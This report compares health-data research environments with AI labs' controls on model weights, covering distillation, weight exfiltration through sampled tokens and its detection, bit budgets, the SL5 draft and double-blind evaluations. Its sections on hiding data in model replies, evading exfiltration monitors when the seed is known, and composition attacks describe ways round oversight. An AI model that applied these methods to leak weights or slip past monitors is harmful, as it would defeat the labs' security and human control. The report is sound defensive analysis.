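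Theorists have gone further under simplifying assumptions. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) shows how to recover the weights of attention, a central component of language models, in a simplified setting that the paper says has no immediate implications. *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (2025) cites a proof by Liu and Moitra that, in a theoretical setting, someone can learn any "low rank" language model by querying it. None of these works recovers a complete commercial model.

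A researcher inside a lab could ask for much more than OpenAI's customers can, including the values that enter and leave any layer. Those values would make the equations far easier to solve, but a thief would still need enough equations. It takes at least 100 million numbers to determine a layer with 100 million independent weights, so someone who knows nothing about the layer in advance would have to export at least as much data as the weights themselves contain.

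### Distillation: copying what the model does

A competitor may not need the weights. In distillation, someone collects a strong model's answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. The new model gains some of the strong model's abilities, even though it has different weights and may have a different design.

This takes far less data than copying because the second model can usually write grammatical sentences and simple programs before it is trained on the first answer, so the answers only have to supply what it lacks. A page of 500 English words takes about 3 kilobytes, so a million one-page answers would fill 3 gigabytes, or 0.3% of a terabyte. The lab with 1,000 researchers could release that in three days if each researcher released 1 megabyte a day. At 10 kilobytes each a day, it would take 300 days. Rinberg and colleagues report that language models can compress text to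 a tenth of its size, which would shorten the 300 days to about a month.

*Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) puts the cost at under $300 to imitate two commercial embedding models, which convert text into lists of numbers for search engines. Large language models are harder to imitate, and Brown and colleagues note that distilled models typically perform significantly worse than the originals. Developers still worry about the method. In 2025, OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used answers from OpenAI's models to imitate them, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report from the British think tank RUSI (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026).

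Hurel and colleagues count distillation as a form of model theft. After workshops with developers, evaluators and security specialists, they rated the risk of theft as medium for people who can only query a model and high for people who can read its internals. They list no such risk for people who see only evaluation results, which makes sense because a test score contains almost nothing that another model could learn from.

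In a 2026 experiment, Rinberg and colleagues tested how little information can be useful. A small Anthropic model, Haiku, attempted a problem and wrote ten yes-or-no questions about its solution. A larger model, Opus, answered them, and Haiku tried again. On easier tests, Haiku then solved 23% to 72% of the problems it had failed but Opus could solve. On harder tests, it solved 7% to 38%.

Those figures overstate how much ability ten bits can carry. Much of the gain came from Haiku checking its own work, since it did nearly as well on most of the easier tests when it answered its own questions. On one set of school mathematics problems, it recovered 19% by itself and 23% with help from Opus. Opus could also see the correct solution when it replied. On the hardest problems, Opus contributed more when it wrote the questions as well as answering them, and the share Haiku recovered rose from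 6.5% to 13.1%. The ten bits helped with one problem at a time and did not permanently improve Haiku.

Because of distillation, the kind of result matters as well as its size. A megabyte of a model's best answers has some value for training a competitor, whereas the same amount of test scores is almost useless. Safety researchers often need to read long transcripts, and they could do so inside the secure system, as OpenSAFELY's users view results in Airlock. Exporting transcripts from a model already on sale adds little risk because anyone can buy similar answers. The limit should be tighter for transcripts from an unreleased model.

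### Checking whether answers carry hidden data

A thief who controls the computer running a model could hide weights in the model's ordinary replies. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, then uses a random number to choose one. Several tokens often read equally well, so the thief can encode data in the choice between them, and a reader would see nothing odd.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the lab record each prompt, each reply and the seed that determines the random numbers. A separate, trusted computer then reruns a random sample and checks whether the model should have chosen the tokens in each reply. Checking a reply takes less computing time than generating it, because the computer can check all the tokens at once instead of producing them one by one.

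The match is rarely perfect, even when nobody has tampered with the system. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different totals. When two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one the model picks. In the 2025 experiments, rounding left more than one possible choice for about 2% of tokens. A careful thief can hide data only in choices that the checking computer would accept as normal variation.

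This lets the lab calculate the most data that could leak. A token can carry no hidden data if the checker would accept only one token at that point in the reply, one bit if it would accept two, and two bits if it would accept four. Adding up these bits gives an upper limit for any hiding method, including ones nobody has thought of. For a model with 30 billion parameters, Rinberg and colleagues found that less than 0.5% of the traffic could carry hidden data. At that rate, stealing one terabyte would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

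The guarantee holds only if the thief does not control the checking computer, alter the logs or know in advance which replies the computer will check. The method does not cover physical theft or information leaked through signals such as the timing of replies.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested the approach against patient attackers in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, published in October. A rule that raises an alarm at the first suspicious token will eventually do so on an honest system, probably within a few dozen replies if it wrongly flags one token in 10,000. When the researchers ran the 2025 rule this way, it raised an alarm on at least 98% of the honest sequences of 250 replies and missed every attack by a thief who did not know the seed. The comparison is a little harsh, because the 2025 paper left each operator to decide how to combine suspicious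 tokens into an alarm.

Their replacement collects evidence over many replies and gives more weight to mismatches that rounding is unlikely to explain. They designed it to keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%, as long as the model, the equipment and the mix of prompts do not change. It caught every attack by thieves who did not know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 replies, and raised no false alarms.

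Thieves who knew the seed could restrict themselves to near-ties, and some of them escaped detection. On one model, a leak of 0.03 bits per token went undetected for all 250 replies. At that rate, leaking a terabyte would take more than 260 trillion tokens, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,500, or some 6,400 words. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that such leaks may be too slow for bulk theft of weights but still allow the theft of small secrets.

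AI labs have many small secrets besides encryption keys. A training method that works unusually well may fit in a paragraph. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) therefore protects not only the weights but also research and software that would help a rival develop a comparable model. A table comparing five training methods takes up only a few hundred bytes and would pass any practical size limit, so somebody who understands the research has to read it, just as a checker has to read a table of diagnoses.

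A lab could also check research results by rerunning the code on a second computer. If the same code and checkpoint produce a different table, someone may have tampered with the first computer. But if the researcher's own code hides weights in its results, both computers will produce the same table and the results will pass the check. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for chatbots, where their method does not stop a model whose intended behaviour reveals its weights. A lab would therefore have to review the code as well as rerun it.

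Reviewing each program separately might not be enough either. Thiergart and colleagues warn that current AI chips have no mechanism to stop someone from combining individually authorised operations to leak data. DataSHIELD's approved functions have a similar weakness.

### A bit budget compared with a privacy budget

A lab could limit the total amount of data that ever leaves the system holding a checkpoint. This limit would work somewhat like the privacy budget in differential privacy. If all the released results contain at most B bits, there are at most 2^B possible versions of them, so seeing them can multiply a thief's chance of guessing the whole checkpoint by at most 2^B. The corresponding factor in differential privacy is e^ε.

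Leaking the same number of bits can do much more damage with medical records than with model weights. One bit can turn an even guess about a diagnosis into certainty. A model that compresses to 144 gigabytes contains more than a trillion bits, and more than 99% of them are still unknown after a gigabyte of releases. Dinur and Nissim's attack on a medical database works because each patient's bit is valuable by itself, whereas a thief can do little with a scattered 1% of a model's weights.

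A bit budget is also much easier to apply to ordinary research code, because nobody has to work out how much noise each statistic needs. A computer can count the bytes in a file without interpreting its contents, and the results stay exact. Researchers could write any program they liked, as long as its output was small. The drawback is that a large but harmless file uses up the budget, while a tiny file containing the lab's best idea uses almost none of it.

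The hard part is deciding how big the budget should be. Suppose a lab limits total releases to a tenth of the size of the smallest useful copy of a model. If that copy is 144 gigabytes, 1,000 researchers each releasing 10 kilobytes a day would use up the budget in almost four years. If it is only 12.5 gigabytes, as in Brown and colleagues' untested projection, they would use it up in about four months.

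A bit budget, unlike a privacy budget, also depends on what the thief already has. Rinberg and colleagues' proof assumes the weights are a random string of bits that the thief has never seen, which is wrong if the thief holds an earlier checkpoint. In that case, the budget has to be small compared with the difference between that checkpoint and the protected weights, which may be hundreds of times smaller than the model.

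A privacy budget for health data is hard to renew because a diagnosis can remain sensitive for the rest of a patient's life. Model weights lose much of their value when better models appear, so a lab could start a new budget for each new model. Checkpoints from the same training run would have to share a budget, because information leaked about one also helps a thief reconstruct the next.

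## Which similar controls have been proposed or adopted for model weights?

The draft SL5 standard, the most detailed proposal for protecting model weights, already includes a limit on outgoing data. Thiergart and colleagues published it in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI labs to be able to reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029. Security engineers from AI labs helped develop the draft, but that does not commit their employers to anything. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chips.

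### Inside a weight enclave

Under the draft, a lab does its most sensitive research on a network with no connection to the outside world. That network contains weight enclaves, which are smaller isolated networks that hold the protected models and the systems that need their weights. The lab trains, fine-tunes and runs those models inside an enclave, and does interpretability research on them there too. Work on less sensitive models stays in the wider network.

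The draft bans interactive coding in an enclave, so researchers cannot log in and experiment there. Suppose a researcher wants to measure which parts of a protected model become active when it gives a false answer. She would write her program in the wider network, where she could debug it on a less sensitive model. The lab would then test the program and add a cryptographic signature, which stops matching if anyone alters the program afterwards. The AI chips in the enclave would check the signature and run only programs with a valid one.

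This is remote execution with a stricter check on submitted programs than most health and statistical agencies use. LISSY blocks a list of known dangerous commands, and OpenSAFELY runs the code that an approved researcher submits, but an enclave would run only programs that the lab had approved in advance. The draft gives no timeframe for approval. Even a one-line change makes a new program, so a researcher who revises an experiment ten times might need ten approvals.

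A protected model can write the code for AI-designed experiments, but that code runs outside the enclave, in a confined environment with few privileges and no direct access to the protected weights. Thiergart and colleagues chose this arrangement so that the code can run without a full human review.

The draft also controls people and rooms, much as a census research data centre does. Two people must authorise any operation on the weights, and at least one must hold the highest of five clearances. All the network's equipment, including researchers' computers, must be in secure rooms without wireless devices. Only people with the highest clearance may enter these rooms unescorted, and two of them must always be present. Read literally, researchers without that clearance would need an escort all day. The draft reserves the highest clearance for custodians of the weights, so a lab with hundreds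 of researchers would have to give it to far more people or keep most researchers out.

Labs also need to check incoming data, because a poisoned file could sabotage a model. OpenSAFELY avoids this problem by not letting researchers upload data. AI labs constantly need outside text and code, so under the draft, new data would wait in a separate area until software has screened them and people have reviewed anything suspicious. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available screening would not stop a sophisticated attacker.

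### Limiting what leaves the enclave

Hardware at the edge of each enclave would cap the rate at which data can leave. Because the cap is physical, it would still work if an attacker had taken over the lab's software undetected. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted physical media. Each enclave would have to fit in one facility and could not connect directly to another, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

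The cap depends on the assumption that "covered models are substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary". If that is wrong for a lab, the lab needs other controls. The time a theft would take depends on the rate the cap allows. The draft tells labs to choose that rate based on the size of the model and the attackers they expect, and lists the exact threshold as an open question.

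A lab can stay under the cap by moving systems that need a lot of data into the enclave or by shrinking results before they leave. Thiergart and colleagues suggest combining measurements into summaries and removing the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They also suggest that a protected model could send out only the outline of an experiment, which a weaker model outside would carry out. Removing the reasoning would make safety research harder, because anyone who wants to read it for signs of deception would have to do so inside the enclave.

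The draft calls for monitoring traffic and searching for hidden data, but it does not require anyone to read results before they leave the enclave, as OpenSAFELY's two checkers do. A paragraph describing a valuable training method could therefore pass to the wider network. That network is isolated and in a guarded building, so a thief would still have to memorise the paragraph or smuggle it out. But the lab will eventually want to publish some findings or use them elsewhere, and this version of the draft does not explain how it should release them.

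Signing programs does not prevent "composition attacks", which combine permitted operations. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that current AI chips "lack mechanisms preventing" them. For example, one signed operation might select a block of numbers and another might write numbers to a log. Each is harmless alone, but an attacker who controls the computer that sends instructions to the chip could use them together to copy out weights.

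The draft describes two possible remedies. Software built into the chip could accept operations only in an approved order, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. Alternatively, the lab could merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify that these cannot leak data, alone or together. Thiergart and colleagues do not yet know whether either approach is practical for training, fine-tuning or interpretability research. The second would probably suit interpretability least, because interpretability researchers keep inventing new operations.

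### RAND's recommendations

Several of these ideas come from RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights, which also recommended steps that labs could take sooner. It advised labs to keep all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and to give fewer people access. It also advised them to harden the interfaces through which staff use a model, so that nobody can extract the weights that way.

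British health bodies set out to centralise copies of their data when they moved from sending out extracts to using trusted research environments. A lab whose researchers keep checkpoints in their own folders has to protect every folder, and may not know how many copies exist. UK Biobank's trouble with old downloads shows how hard it is to regain control of copies later.

For the longer term, RAND recommended physical limits on bandwidth and completely isolated networks for training and research. The SL5 draft turns both into specific requirements. RAND also recommended confidential computing, in which a chip keeps data encrypted in memory while processing it, so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. OpenMined, a non-profit software developer, has since used that technology in pilots with AI companies.

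### What AI labs have published

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun limiting how fast data could leave the systems holding its model weights. The limits were part of a stricter set of protections called ASL-3, which included more than 100 security controls. Two people had to authorise access to the weights, and the company restricted which programs could run on staff computers.

Anthropic called the data limits "preliminary" and did not publish a figure. It expected to tighten them until a thief would struggle to remove the weights before someone noticed. This is a more modest aim than that of the SL5 draft, whose cap is supposed to prevent the theft even if nobody detects it.

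The ASL-3 protections were also aimed at less capable attackers. In its accompanying report, Anthropic describes them as protection against non-state attackers. The company's policy at the time also excluded "sophisticated" insiders from their scope, defining these as people who had access, or could request temporary access, to systems that process the weights. That definition covers the researchers who work on checkpoints. Two-person authorisation makes it harder for one of these researchers to act alone, but Anthropic did not promise that its controls would stop them.

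OpenAI described similar controls in a June 2024 post about the security of its research systems. More than one person had to approve access to stored research weights, and the systems could send data only to approved internet addresses. An address list alone would not stop someone who compromised an approved destination from sending a large file there.

The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, proposed increasingly strict controls for more capable models but didn't describe controls already in place. At one level, people outside the core research team would need an exception to access a model's weights on their own. At a higher level, staff would be able to use models only from hardened workstations that logged their activity. The company later replaced these levels with ones based on RAND's.

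These documents leave out much of what a census researcher can read in a public handbook. They do not say how many people can access the weights, whether an approved researcher may copy a checkpoint, or who checks results before release. Labs have some reason to keep such details private, because the exact data limit would help a thief plan. But outsiders then cannot judge whether the limit is low enough.

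### RUSI's matrix for outside researchers

Companies also have to decide how much access to give outsiders who test their models. In 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers, much as a statistical office sends out a licensed data file. The full weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

Hurel and colleagues' theft ratings are part of a larger matrix that covers several kinds of access and harm and draws on the views of 39 experts. Google supported the project. The table gives some of the ratings for closed models, whose weights are not public. "High" means that the access is a main route to the harm, and "medium" means that it makes the harm meaningfully easier.

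| What the outsider can do | Model theft | Tampering with the model | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send queries and read the answers | Medium | Not rated | Low |
| Read the model's internals | High | Not rated | High |
| Change the model's internals | Medium | High | Medium |
| See evaluation data and results | Not rated | Low | High |

Hurel and colleagues consider permission to change a model the riskiest kind of access overall, because someone could remove its safety training or insert a hidden fault. Health research carries no comparable risk, because researchers' programs work on extracts and cannot alter a patient's medical record. An AI lab could get the same protection by letting researchers fine-tune a temporary copy inside the secure system, then deleting it.

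The matrix is less useful for comparing ways of giving researchers the same kind of access. Someone who downloads the weights and someone who submits a program and receives a ten-line table both count as reading the model's internals, although only the first then has a copy of the model. The ratings also reflect expert judgement rather than measured rates of theft, and the report calls them indicative.

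The distinction between downloading and submitting code appears only in a separate list of controls. To prevent theft, Hurel and colleagues suggest logging researchers' sessions, requiring researchers to destroy data afterwards, and using "no-export environments", a term they use once and do not define. If it means that nothing may leave, such an environment is stricter than a trusted research environment and would suit few researchers, because most need to take away at least a score. If checked results may leave, somebody still has to decide what counts as a result.

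### OpenMined's early pilots

Of these examples, OpenMined's software, PySyft, comes closest to applying the health researchers' method to AI systems. It gives an outsider a mock model or dummy data, which OpenMined calls mock data. The outsider writes code using the mock version and submits the code to the organisation that holds the real model or data. The organisation reads the code and decides whether to run it.

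In an early pilot, outside researchers studied the algorithm that recommends videos on the video site Dailymotion. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) explains that the company put each video's title and tags on a secure server, along with data showing how strongly the algorithm recommended it. The researchers developed their code on mock data and proposed a topic to the company. The data on the server could show whether the algorithm was amplifying certain kinds of content. The researchers did not need the algorithm itself because they were studying a record of its behaviour.

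Another pilot let an outside evaluator look for harmful material in the private data used to train a language model. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* says that the evaluator used mock data to work out what to ask and completed the analysis without being able to read the real data directly. EleutherAI, an AI research group that also published an account of the pilot, says the topic was chosen because dangerous material in the training data can indicate what dangerous knowledge a model has. The pilot's method is close to OpenSAFELY's, with training documents in place of patient records.

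### Running a model where neither side can see everything

Testing a model is harder to arrange when the tester also needs to keep the test questions secret. If the company sees the questions, they may end up in its training data, and the model's later scores will mean little. But if the company sends the model to the tester, it risks losing the weights. OpenMined's later pilots tried to protect both sides with a hardware enclave, a protected area inside a computer's chips that encrypts everything in its memory. This is quite different from SL5's weight enclave, despite the similar name.

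A hardware enclave can also prove which software it is running. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign a digital fingerprint of the software. Both parties compare that fingerprint with the one they expect before sending anything in. They still have to trust the manufacturer, and trust that it will not conspire with the company that operates the computer.

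*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body. A researcher wrote a test using mock versions of the model and the questions. After both organisations had read and approved the code, the enclave ran it on the "real" model and questions. Only the researcher received the results, and the enclave then shut down.

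The trial put nothing valuable at risk, because it used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's model and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's questions. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Transferring the files and running the test took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. The trial showed that two organisations could follow the procedure, but it did not test whether a determined attacker could defeat it. The researcher could also see the model's full architecture, which a company would normally want to hide.

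In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced the first such test of a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares the test to an exam whose questions stay secret until the day. AVERI, an institute that works on auditing AI companies, ran it with questions from MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks. The questions covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and came from a reserve that no model had processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions about harmful content.

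Both tests ran on Google's cloud, in an enclave with a single Nvidia H100 chip. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tests ran successfully but does not give the model's scores.

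The design lets each side hide parts of its code from the other. Software checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. DataSHIELD restricts researchers similarly. But Gemini depends on some of Google's own unpublished functions, and replacing them would have taken too much engineering work. The testers therefore could not inspect all the code, and AVERI accepted this.

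The testers also had to trust Google more than the design intended. Google owned the model and ran the cloud, and its services checked the enclave's fingerprint. Outsiders could not rebuild every part of the enclave's software to confirm which code the fingerprint represented. These weaknesses mainly threatened the secrecy of the testers' questions. Google's weights were safer because they stayed on Google's own cloud and the testers could only send questions to the model.

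Because Google was kept from seeing the answers, it could not check them before they went to the tester. That is acceptable when the tester receives ordinary answers, which any customer could get by asking the same questions. Skipping the check would be much riskier in interpretability research, where the tester's code might read the weights and write them into its results. A company that agreed not to look at those results would have to rely on reviewing the code and strictly limiting the size of the results.

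It is unclear how well this method would work for the largest models. In January 2026, before the Gemini tests, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concluded that the method needed to become significantly more efficient before it could handle leading models. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5% and say that legal agreements and code review are now the main obstacle. But they ran a small model on one chip. Models with more than a trillion parameters need many chips, and the team plans to protect the connections between them next. The 2024 trial's report warned that the timing of messages between chips could reveal information about a model.

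Other organisations are taking up the approach. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on AI evaluations and plans to use what it learns in voluntary standards. *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a service that hospitals can use to test medical AI models on real patient data in a single hardware enclave, without exposing the data or the model's code.

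## Do health data systems and AI labs face the same adversary?

A health data centre and a weight enclave can both run a researcher's code without giving her the data or weights, but their designers expect different threats. Health data holders mostly expect honest researchers who make mistakes or take shortcuts. An AI lab that aims for SL5 expects a foreign intelligence service, which may have recruited the researcher, stolen her password or taken over the computer that runs her code.

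### The honest researcher who cuts corners

Output checkers look for accidental disclosures. *The SACRO guide to statistical output checking* (Ritchie, 2023) tells them to assume that any problem comes from poor statistics or a mistake, and not to consider "bad hat" actors, because checkers probably could not detect a researcher who falsified results to smuggle out confidential facts, and vetting should already have kept such a person out. Eurostat also describes output checking as a guard against accidents, since even a trained analyst in a secure room may produce a revealing table by mistake.

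Experience supports this trust in researchers. Hafner, Lenz and Ritchie report in *User-centred threat identification for anonymised microdata* that one secure facility had three deliberate misuses and about ten genuine mistakes in some 6,000 visits over ten years. They knew of no researcher anywhere who had maliciously tried to identify people in confidential research files. Researchers who broke the rules on purpose did so for convenience. In the worst case they describe, a group found a flaw in the controls and downloaded a dataset piece by piece over several months because they wanted it on their own computers.

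Arenas, Atkins and colleagues (2019), in *Design choices for productive, secure, data-intensive research at scale in the cloud*, call this a "workaround breach". Researchers who use secure environments tend to be good with computers, and some treat a security rule as one more technical obstacle. Stricter rules can therefore backfire, because researchers who face heavy controls on data that hardly need them stop taking the controls seriously and look for ways round them.

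Researcher training reflects the same view of people. In *Using Pedagogical and Psychological Insights to Train Analysts Using Confidential Data*, Green and Ritchie (2023) describe how they designed Britain's Safe Researcher Training. They call the risk of malicious misuse by genuine researchers "vanishingly small", but expect some to bend the rules to avoid onerous restrictions. Older courses warned researchers about fines and prison. Green and Ritchie argue that academics work mainly out of interest in their subject, and that a course built on threats leaves them bored and resentful. Their course tries to make researchers feel that they and the data holder are on the same side. Five Safes' *What is a Safe Person?* explains that "safe people" is about how far a data holder can trust someone who, being human, will make silly mistakes and look for shortcuts, and has nothing to do with whether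 that person is good or bad.

Ritchie also objects to what he calls "what if..?" arguments, in which someone keeps inventing ways a result might identify a person and wants each one disproved. He would rather assume a result is harmless, look for a specific chain of events that could cause a breach, and ask whether it is plausible. This stops a research centre from refusing everything, but it works less well against an attacker who searches for the chain of events that the defender dismissed.

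The lack of known malicious cases is also weaker evidence about spies than about researchers. Hafner and colleagues accept that some breaches may remain undiscovered, but they consider that point unhelpful in practice and note that data managers discuss their problems freely with one another. That is a fair answer for academics, whose shortcuts tend to be discovered. But RAND reports that most intrusions by the most advanced attackers last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security specialists it interviewed said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

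### The Alan Turing Institute's tiers

Arenas and colleagues, many of whom worked at the Alan Turing Institute, did consider hostile outsiders. They sorted research projects into five tiers by how sensitive the information is, and described the threats that matter at the higher tiers.

| Tier | Information | Main threats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Public data | Someone has put sensitive data in the wrong tier |
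| 1 | Unpublished data that would do no harm if published | Rival researchers |
| 2 | De-identified data that the team is confident nobody can re-identify | Workarounds, and data that turn out to be identifiable after all |
| 3 | Most personal data | Break-ins by journalists, pressure groups, individual hackers and most criminals |
| 4 | Data whose release would endanger people, or that states are likely to target | States and major organised crime, which may also infiltrate the project team |

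A tier applies to one stage of a project rather than to a dataset, because combining two harmless datasets can produce a sensitive one. From Tier 2 upwards, an independent referee helps choose the tier. Referees also review code and data entering or leaving the environment, to give the data's owner evidence that the team is following the rules.

The Alan Turing Institute has built software that sets up such environments. According to its *Sensitivity tiers*, Tier 2 blocks connections to the internet and stops researchers from copying and pasting text to their own computers. Tier 3 also limits which add-on software they can install. At the Institute itself, researchers on Tier 3 projects must use computers without administrator rights, in rooms that only known researchers can enter.

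Most patient records would belong in Tier 3. A model checkpoint that foreign states want to steal would belong in Tier 4, which the software does not support. The Institute says it has not yet worked on a Tier 4 project and has thought only to a limited extent about the controls one would need. Arenas and colleagues advise anyone who suspects their data belong in Tier 4 to reconsider going ahead with the project, which for an AI lab would mean reconsidering whether to train the model.

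### RAND's attackers and the SL5 draft

RAND bases its security levels for model weights on attackers' capabilities. Each level corresponds to one of five categories of "operational capacity" (OC), which describe the resources available to a single operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses the same categories.

| Category | People | Time | Budget, up to | Typical attacker |
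|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some security expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyist |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | $1 million | Criminal syndicate, disgruntled employee |
| OC4 | 100 specialists with state support | A year | $10 million | Intelligence agency on a standard operation |
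| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Leading state on a top-priority operation |

The Institute's Tier 3 covers only part of OC3 because it excludes highly capable organised crime. Arenas and colleagues expect hostile people inside the project team only at Tier 4, whereas RAND puts insiders in OC3. A disgruntled employee has far less money and expertise than a criminal syndicate but starts with access to the systems. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a lab that has reached only SL2.

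Thiergart and colleagues wrote the SL5 draft with OC5 attackers in mind. Their main example is a lab that has almost automated its own AI research. Whoever steals that lab's model could use it to develop the next one, and a rival state that cannot steal the model may try to sabotage it. The lab therefore has to protect the weights from tampering as well as copying. Nevo writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against such an attacker.

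### What a theft is worth

Hafner and colleagues describe a German legal rule that treats a research file as anonymous if identifying the people in it would cost more than the information is worth. This is a sensible test for most survey data, since few people would spend thousands of euros to learn a stranger's income. Model weights fail it badly. RAND cites a reported training cost of nearly $200 million for Google's 2023 model Gemini Ultra. An OC4 operation, with a budget of $10 million, could steal the weights for about a twentieth of that.

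States can also spread their costs over many targets, because an agency that has developed a way into a common piece of software can reuse it at little cost. RAND cites reports that American spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, and that North Korea was spending $400 million to $800 million on such work by 2015.

The adversaries also differ in patience, which matters because several health-data controls work by slowing people down. Statistics Canada's limit of ten programs a day would discourage a student with a thesis to finish, but an OC5 operation can keep working for years. A lab can still rely on delay if the theft would take longer than the model stays valuable.

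Legal penalties deter people whom the courts can reach. An economist who leaks census records risks up to five years in prison, a $250,000 fine and the end of her career. An intelligence officer abroad risks almost nothing, and the fine would be trivial next to an OC5 budget of $1 billion. An employee the officer recruits does risk prison, but the officer may offer her a lot of money or threaten her with something worse. RAND lists both bribery and extortion among the ways to steal weights.

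A hundredth of a medical database gives a thief thousands of usable records, while a hundredth of a model is nearly worthless. Three deliberate misuses in 6,000 visits is a good record for a statistical office, but a lab could lose everything its controls were meant to protect in a single misuse.

### A recruited insider

A recruited insider can pass every check that a health data holder makes on people. Accreditation confirms that a researcher has the right degree and a real job, and training teaches her to be careful, but neither would reveal that a foreign agency has approached her. The SL5 draft would require much more vetting: a disclosure form modelled on the one used for US government clearances, interviews with the employee and her referees for the two highest clearances, and a new check every 13 months at the top level. Thiergart and colleagues still consider private vetting inherently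 limited. They leave open whether labs will need help from governments, which can look at records that companies cannot.

Remote execution protects better because it does not depend on the researcher's loyalty. An OpenSAFELY user who takes a bribe still cannot open a file of patient records. A recruiter would do better to approach one of the few staff who can, so the system reduces the number of people worth recruiting. Having two checkers also helps if both must approve a file and either would normally refuse it, because a recruiter would then need to win over both.

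Controls on files cannot stop an insider from describing a training method in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied the theft of this kind of knowledge with 20 specialists, whose top concerns were consistently recruitment, bribery and careless conversation. The researchers estimate that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival with enough chips and engineers could therefore gain a lot from one good idea.

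### Stolen credentials

Someone who steals a researcher's login gets the access that her vetting, training and approved project gave her. The people who took UK Biobank's data used colleagues' accounts. Requiring a second proof of identity makes a stolen password less useful. The Turing Institute's Tier 3 rules go further by also requiring an approved computer in a restricted room.

If an impostor gets in, the damage depends on what the real researcher could see. At a census centre, or in a research environment that works like one, the impostor could read individual records and remember or photograph them. Under remote execution, the impostor could only submit programs and receive results that had passed the usual checks, so output checking works as well against an impostor as against the real researcher.

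### A compromised platform

Output checks protect data only if everything leaving the server has to pass through them. An attacker who controls the server could send files out by another route, delete the logs, or show the checkers one table and release another.

Research on secure environments mostly leaves defence against hackers to others. Arenas and colleagues assume that the environment runs in a certified data centre with good security practices, and Green and Ritchie exclude hackers from the scope of their paper. That is reasonable for a statistician or a trainer, but a lab that copies a research environment's rules cannot expect them to keep a state's hackers out of its servers.

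Tier 3 does help in one way, by limiting which add-on software researchers can install. This makes it harder for an attacker to get in through a widely used package. The specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought attackers at every level could exploit open-source software this way. The SL5 draft adds defences that research environments usually lack, such as AI chips that hide the weights from the host computer.

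### Code that deceives its reviewer

Staff who read health researchers' programs look for slips, such as a command that prints patients' records. A dishonest researcher could write code that looks normal but hides data in its results. Suppose her program calculates 100 average blood pressures, each from thousands of patients, and replaces the last two digits of each with digits that encode patients' data. Two digits have 100 possible values, so each average can hold about 6.6 bits, and the whole table could hold a yes-or-no diagnosis for about 660 people. The table would still pass every rule about minimum counts. This is why Ritchie doubts that checkers could catch deliberate falsification.

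Rounding the averages leaves fewer digits to hide data in. Publishing the code, as OpenSAFELY does, gives outsiders a chance to notice the trick, although a skilled programmer could make it look like an ordinary mistake.

The same table would be almost useless for stealing a model. It could carry 83 bytes of the weights, so a thief would need about 12 billion such tables to copy a terabyte. But one table could hold two 256-bit encryption keys, so a lab has to keep such keys away from researchers' programs.

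### Ordinary failures and exceptional attackers

An article in Times Higher Education argues that failures in data governance rarely come from dramatic cyberattacks and more often from ordinary behaviour, such as misunderstanding a rule or sharing too much. AI labs are also vulnerable to their own mistakes. The specialists in the 2026 RAND study judged that even an OC1 amateur could exploit exposed passwords, wrong settings, former employees and staff who fall for a trick.

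Even a lab that worries mainly about states has good reason to adopt the health-data controls, because an intelligence agency can use an exposed password as easily as an amateur can. If the lab keeps its checkpoints in one place and inspects what leaves, the agency has to find a harder and probably more expensive way in.

Workarounds may be the most important link between the two kinds of threat. If a lab makes researchers wait a week for each experiment, one of them might quietly copy a checkpoint to a less protected server to save time. She means no harm, but an agency that has already broken into that server can then take the model. Arenas and colleagues hold themselves morally responsible when researchers avoid a secure facility because it is too hard to use. A lab would have the same reason to make its secure system fast and convenient.

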